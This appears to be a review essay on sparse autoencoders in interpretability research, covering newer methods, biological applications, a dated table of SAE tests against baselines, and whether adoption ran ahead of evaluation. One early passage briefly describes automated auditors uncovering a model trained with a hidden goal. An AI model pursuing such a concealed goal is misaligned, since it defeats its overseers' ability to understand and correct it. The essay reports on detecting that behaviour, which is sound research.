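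The new method's training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, which is a familiar weakness. The explanations sometimes contain false details, such as naming a king who isn't mentioned in a passage about his dynasty. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur over several tokens. When they edited an explanation to replace "rabbit" with "mouse" and steered Opus 4.6 with the difference, the rhyme changed about half the time. The method also normally takes far more computation than running an SAE, because a language model must write several paragraphs for each explanation.

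Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did, however, compare the method with baselines on one important task. They asked automated auditors to investigate the model with the hidden goal. Auditors with natural language autoencoders were better at finding the cause of its behaviour, and some succeeded without access to the training data behind it. This test was harder than the one in the earlier transcoder study, where the researchers knew the answer.

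Anthropic moved further from SAEs in July 2026 with *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The paper's main tool is the Jacobian lens, a new technique that looks for the concepts a model is ready to put into words. Anthropic calls the representations of these concepts the J-space. Once "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude could still hold a normal conversation but lost more complex abilities. SAEs might have helped to explore the same question, but the central findings rely on the Jacobian lens to choose which representations to study.

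### Proteins, genomes and other data

SAEs may be more useful in fields where people know less about what a model has learned. People can often guess which concepts a language model needs, but they can't guess which ones a model trained on protein sequences needs. Peng and colleagues cite Adams and colleagues (2025), who trained SAEs on protein language models and found latents that predict properties such as how well a protein withstands heat. Biologists can treat these latents as hypotheses about how a protein's structure affects its function.

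They also cite Evo 2, a model of genomes from all domains of life, as a promising example. Tom McGrath of Goodfire, who had questioned DeepMind's decision to step back from sparse autoencoders, was one of its many authors. His argument for unsupervised learning applies better to this kind of work than to finding harmful requests, which people can already label.

SAEs are central to the protein work, but Peng and colleagues don't report a baseline for either biological example. A linear probe might predict heat resistance just as well if biologists have measured enough proteins. The SAE would be more valuable if it pointed to a structural pattern that nobody had thought to measure. Biologists could then heat proteins made with and without the pattern to test directly whether it affects heat resistance, even if the latent that suggested it was incomplete.

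Many of the other uses of SAEs that Peng and colleagues describe are still proposals, such as finding which symptoms in medical records predict what happens to patients, or what judges respond to in bail hearings. The experiments on headlines show how such proposals could be tested, at least for text, because they compared the full method with a version without the SAE.

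## Whether adoption ran ahead of testing

The first broad comparisons of SAEs with simpler methods appeared in early 2025, after several companies had scaled the method up and released weights. Smaller tests came earlier. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, May 2024) compared SAEs with dictionaries built from labelled examples. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, September 2024) tested four public SAEs. The table lists these and other tests alongside the events that spread the method, but leaves out papers that only compared SAEs with one another.

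| Date | Adoption | Tests against other methods |
|---|---|---|
| September–October 2023 | First papers by Cunningham and colleagues and by Bricken and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues compare SAEs with PCA on completing sentences |
| Early 2024 | Bloom releases SAEs for GPT-2 small; Neuronpedia starts building tools for SAEs | |
| March 2024 | | Marks and colleagues remove gender bias from a classifier with SHIFT |
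| April 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes Gated SAEs | |
| May 2024 | Anthropic scales SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet | Makelov and colleagues: SAEs do worse than supervised dictionaries |
| June 2024 | OpenAI trains an SAE on GPT-4 and releases others for GPT-2 small | |
| July 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes JumpReLU and Gemma Scope | |
| September 2024 | | Chaudhary and Geiger: only one of four SAEs matches the simple baseline |
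| October 2024 | Fudan University releases Llama Scope | Anthropic: SAE probes do slightly better on biology misuse. Farrell, Lau and Conmy: SAEs do worse at unlearning |
| January 2025 | | AxBench: SAEs do worse at detection and steering |
| February 2025 | | Kantamneni and colleagues: SAE probes add nothing on average |
| March 2025 | Neuronpedia opens its code | Smith and colleagues: SAE probes do worse on harmful requests |

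The probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues appeared about 16 months after *Towards Monosemanticity* and about 7 months after the release of Gemma Scope. But Makelov's test came only 7 months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, so the length of the delay depends on how broad and practical a test has to be to count.

### What the two early tests found

Makelov and colleagues used sentences like those in Cunningham's experiment, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had identified the parts of the model that handle this task and found that the answer depends on the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first.

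The team built a supervised dictionary with one direction for each value of each property. To get the direction for "the other name is Mary", for example, they averaged the activations for all sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average:

$$u_v = \frac{1}{N_v}\sum_{p\,:\,\text{value}(p)=v} a(p) \;-\; \bar{a}$$

Here a(p) is the activation on sentence p, N_v is the number of sentences with value v, and ā is the average over all sentences. To replace Mary with another name, the team subtracted one direction and added another. More than 80% of the time, the model gave the same answer after these edits as it did when the team swapped in the whole activation from a sentence with the new value.

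SAEs did worse. With SAEs trained only on sentences of this kind, researchers could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the name itself, but they had to edit more latents. With SAEs trained on ordinary web text, as is normal, they often had to edit 32 or more latents to get a clear effect. The latents of these SAEs were still interpretable, and their meanings fitted earlier findings about the model.

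The paper also included an early version of the frozen-decoder check that Korznikov and colleagues published in a larger study almost two years later, in 2026. When both were trained on the task's own sentences, SAEs with random, frozen directions did much worse than fully trained ones. But the frozen SAEs did about as well as fully trained SAEs that had learned from web text. That result is uncomfortable, but it doesn't show that ordinary training achieves nothing, because the frozen SAEs had more relevant training data.

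Chaudhary and Geiger used RAVEL, the test of editing facts about cities. They tried to change which country GPT-2 small places a city in without changing the continent, and the reverse. For each SAE, they trained a selector to choose which latents to swap, then computed a score from 0 to 100 by averaging their success at changing one fact and at preserving the other. Their baseline swapped individual coordinates of the residual stream. As an upper limit, they used distributed alignment search, which learns directions for this task from labelled examples.

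When the aim was to change the country, the plain coordinates scored 71 in layer 1 and 73 in layer 5. OpenAI's SAE scored 73 and 70, and Bloom's scored 43 and 64. Two SAEs from Apollo Research stayed below 60 in both layers, while the supervised method scored 94 in each. Since the supervised directions were linear, an SAE could in principle have found them.

Both tests were small. Chaudhary and Geiger could use only 40 cities and one pair of facts, because GPT-2 small answers so few geography questions correctly. Makelov's team wrote that it had not tuned its SAEs exhaustively and that much better results might be possible.

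### Requests for practical tests

Critics were also asking for this kind of evidence. On 3 April 2024, *Sparsify* (Sharkey, 2024) set out a research agenda with SAEs as one of its core methods. A reader commented that it was unclear whether SAEs served their stated purpose well, and said they would bet against it. The reader asked for either a downstream task that showed the method worked or a strong demonstration that people could explain even a small part of a real model.

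The reader also offered a bet about replacing parts of a model with human-understandable explanations of what those parts do. The reader predicted that, with only mild improvements to SAEs, the resulting model would not match one trained with more than 75% of the original computing power. OpenAI's result two months later supported this prediction. Running GPT-4 on an SAE's reconstructions at a single layer lowered its performance far below the 75% mark, even though the latents had not yet been replaced with explanations.

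Sharkey replied that he wasn't convinced SAEs were the final solution either, but that they were the best available method for ambitious interpretability and that imperfect methods can still teach researchers something. The reader mostly accepted this, but was more worried that many people thought the field was further along than its results showed.

Some of the method's leading researchers shared that concern. *How the AI safety technical landscape has changed in the last year* (tlevin, 2024), published on 26 July 2024, collected comments from people working in AI safety. Neel Nanda wrote that many of the top interpretability teams were now focused on SAEs. He found them very promising, but thought nobody had yet shown convincingly that they could beat baselines in a fair comparison on a practical task. His team released Gemma Scope five days later. At DeepMind, at least, the team's leader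 knew that adoption was ahead of the evidence and considered the method worth the risk.

### How much notice the early tests got

The two early tests seem to have attracted little attention. When Kantamneni and colleagues reviewed earlier work in February 2025, they knew of only two papers in which SAEs had failed to help on a downstream task, Chaudhary and Geiger's and the unlearning study, and they found this number surprisingly low. They named three papers with favourable results on such tasks, plus two on probing. They did not list Makelov's paper among the failures, although Nanda was an author of both that paper and theirs. They may have left it out because its results were mixed and its task, completing sentences about Mary and John, had little practical use.

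*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, an overview of research programmes published in December 2024, lists five critiques under sparse coding, but neither early test is among them. The review lists Chaudhary and Geiger's paper under a separate programme on causal explanations, where someone looking up SAEs could easily miss it.

Two reading lists are weak evidence of what researchers had read. Both tests became more prominent later. SAEBench added RAVEL, and Lamsiyah and colleagues cite Makelov's work alongside Kantamneni's when they advise comparing SAE probes with supervised ones.

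### One researcher's account

*Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* (Tan, 2024) describes how Daniel Tan joined and left the field before the main negative results appeared. He was interested in high-level questions, such as what a model's goals are. Hearing about *Sparse Feature Circuits* convinced him that this kind of approach would finally explain language models from end to end, and he "committed fully to the nascent SAE bandwagon". He built a visualisation tool at a hackathon, then worked on extending the method with transcoders in a training programme run by Nanda.

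The extension showed some promise but was disappointing, and he concluded that existing SAEs might not be good enough to reveal anything useful about circuits. He also looked for the circuits behind refusals in a small Gemma model and found little of interest. He says his results weren't very good and did little to change his mind about specific questions. He mainly learned that the inside of a model is messier than the available theories allow.

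Tan left at the end of December 2024 for research based more on observing how models behave. He mainly blamed his motivation, but also a lack of good mentoring and collaborators. He was uneasy about the timing because he thought practical demonstrations were starting to beat baselines, long-standing critics were withdrawing their doubts, and the wider public had never been so optimistic about interpretability.

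This is one person's account and can't show why others joined or left. It does suggest that a researcher working on SAEs in late 2024, even one who particularly enjoyed criticising interpretability research, could still see the field as gaining momentum. AxBench appeared the following month.

### The claim of over-investment

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at DeepMind wrote, "we speculate that the interpretability community is somewhat over invested in SAEs". They included themselves among those who had put a lot of energy into the method. They thought the best reason for investing so much had been the hope that SAEs would transform the rest of interpretability. That now seemed less likely to them, so the same level of investment was harder to justify.

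This claim is about how much researchers should invest given the new evidence. A large investment could have been reasonable in 2024 and too large by March 2025. Smith and colleagues did not estimate how much the field was investing or how much it should invest.

No reliable yearly count of people, papers or money seems to exist. Anthropic's April 2024 *Circuits Updates* described mechanistic interpretability as a small field that was growing quite quickly. The same month, the reader who questioned Sharkey's agenda called the field massive.

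The best available figures for how many people worked on sparse coding are rough guesses. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* estimates the equivalent of 10 to 50 full-time researchers. The 2025 entry, *Sparse Coding*, gives 50 to 100, so the number could have stayed at 50 or risen tenfold, from 10 to 100. The reviewers spent only about an hour on each entry in 2024 and described themselves as non-specialists in almost all of the subjects.

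The two estimates may also cover different work. The 2025 entry includes Anthropic's transcoder research and many critical papers, so someone who spent the year criticizing SAEs would count as working on them. A higher figure for the year DeepMind stepped back therefore doesn't necessarily mean that more people believed in the method. The 2024 review's only estimate of the money involved is "Millions?".

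Counts of papers are no more reliable. The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues includes 1 study from 2023, 18 from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026, but they warn that these figures are "not a publication-growth curve". They collected 194 distinct candidates, mainly from 2024 onwards, and kept the 138 that fitted their scope. They also dated each study by the version they cited, so OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, which came out in June 2024, counts towards 2025, when a conference published it.

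Without better figures, nobody can say what share of the field's effort went into SAEs, or how much of that effort went into testing them. Chaudhary and Geiger wrote in September 2024 that "researchers have invested more into scaling SAEs, than evaluating them". The computing power used for Gemma Scope alone makes this very plausible, but they didn't measure it.

### Whether the tests could have come sooner

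It was arguably reasonable to train good SAEs before testing the method broadly, because broad tests on capable models needed them. Kantamneni and colleagues, for example, relied on Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. It also made sense to check early whether the method worked on large models, because Bricken and colleagues hadn't known whether it would, and a tool that worked only on toy models would have been of little use for safety.

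Researchers who built SAEs also helped publish the evidence against them. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who led the work on Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, co-wrote both the 113-dataset study and DeepMind's post reporting negative results, as did Nanda. Arthur Conmy worked on the unlearning study and the DeepMind post. Their involvement is a good sign of the field's honesty, but it doesn't show that the tests came at the right time.

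The argument that testing had to wait for released SAEs is weaker for small models. Makelov and colleagues trained their own SAEs, using only GPT-2 small and public text. Chaudhary and Geiger used released SAEs, but these were also for GPT-2 small, and Bloom's SAEs for that model had been available since early 2024. Probing didn't require a large suite of SAEs either. By June 2024, Gao and colleagues had SAEs and 61 labelled datasets, but they used the datasets mainly to compare SAEs with one another. Training ordinary linear probes on the same activations would have taken very little extra work.

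Researchers could have run a small version of the probing study in the first half of 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI had good reason to focus on scaling SAEs to large models, since few others could study models of that size. Smaller groups didn't have that reason, and could have tested SAEs on GPT-2 or Pythia in the meantime.

It is less clear that an early failure would have changed many minds. GPT-2 small is a weak model, and defenders could have blamed poorly trained SAEs. In Chaudhary and Geiger's test, OpenAI's newer TopK design did best, and they noted that scores seemed to rise as SAEs improved. A reader in September 2024 could reasonably have expected the next design to beat the baseline. Gemma Scope made it much harder to blame poor training, which is a point in favour of waiting for it.

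But even an inconclusive test would have been useful, because it would have given designers something to improve other than reconstruction. If 10 to 50 people worked on SAEs during the nine months between Makelov's paper and Kantamneni's, their work came to roughly 8 to 38 person-years. Much of that time went into SAEs that the later tests needed, and some went into the tests themselves, so earlier evidence could have redirected only part of it.
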